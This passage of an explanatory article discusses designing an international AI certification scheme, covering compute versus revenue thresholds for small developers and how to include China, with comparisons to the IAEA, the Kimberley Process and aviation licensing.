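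Lawmakers can exempt smaller companies, as California did with its revenue threshold. But startups dispute that such thresholds spare them the burden, according to Lawfare. A revenue threshold could also exempt a company that has few customers but trains a dangerous model. A threshold based on computing power corresponds more closely to the risk, and public money could pay for inspecting small developers that crossed it.

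China poses a harder problem. If a group led by the United States wrote the standards and then denied chips to uncertified countries, Chinese officials could reasonably see certification as a way to hold their industry back. Chinese developers would then gain little from complying and could sell to other countries outside the scheme. An AI ban without China would also lack the near-complete membership that makes Kimberley's ban effective.

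But if other states waited for China to agree, a scheme might never start. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers' interests differ more over AI than over nuclear power or aviation. They suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, and leaving inspections to each country's own regulator. China already accepts a similar arrangement in aviation, where it recognises foreign flight-crew licences only if they meet international standards. It might accept one for AI if it helped write the standards, although other governments would have to trust Chinese regulators to inspect Chinese companies honestly.
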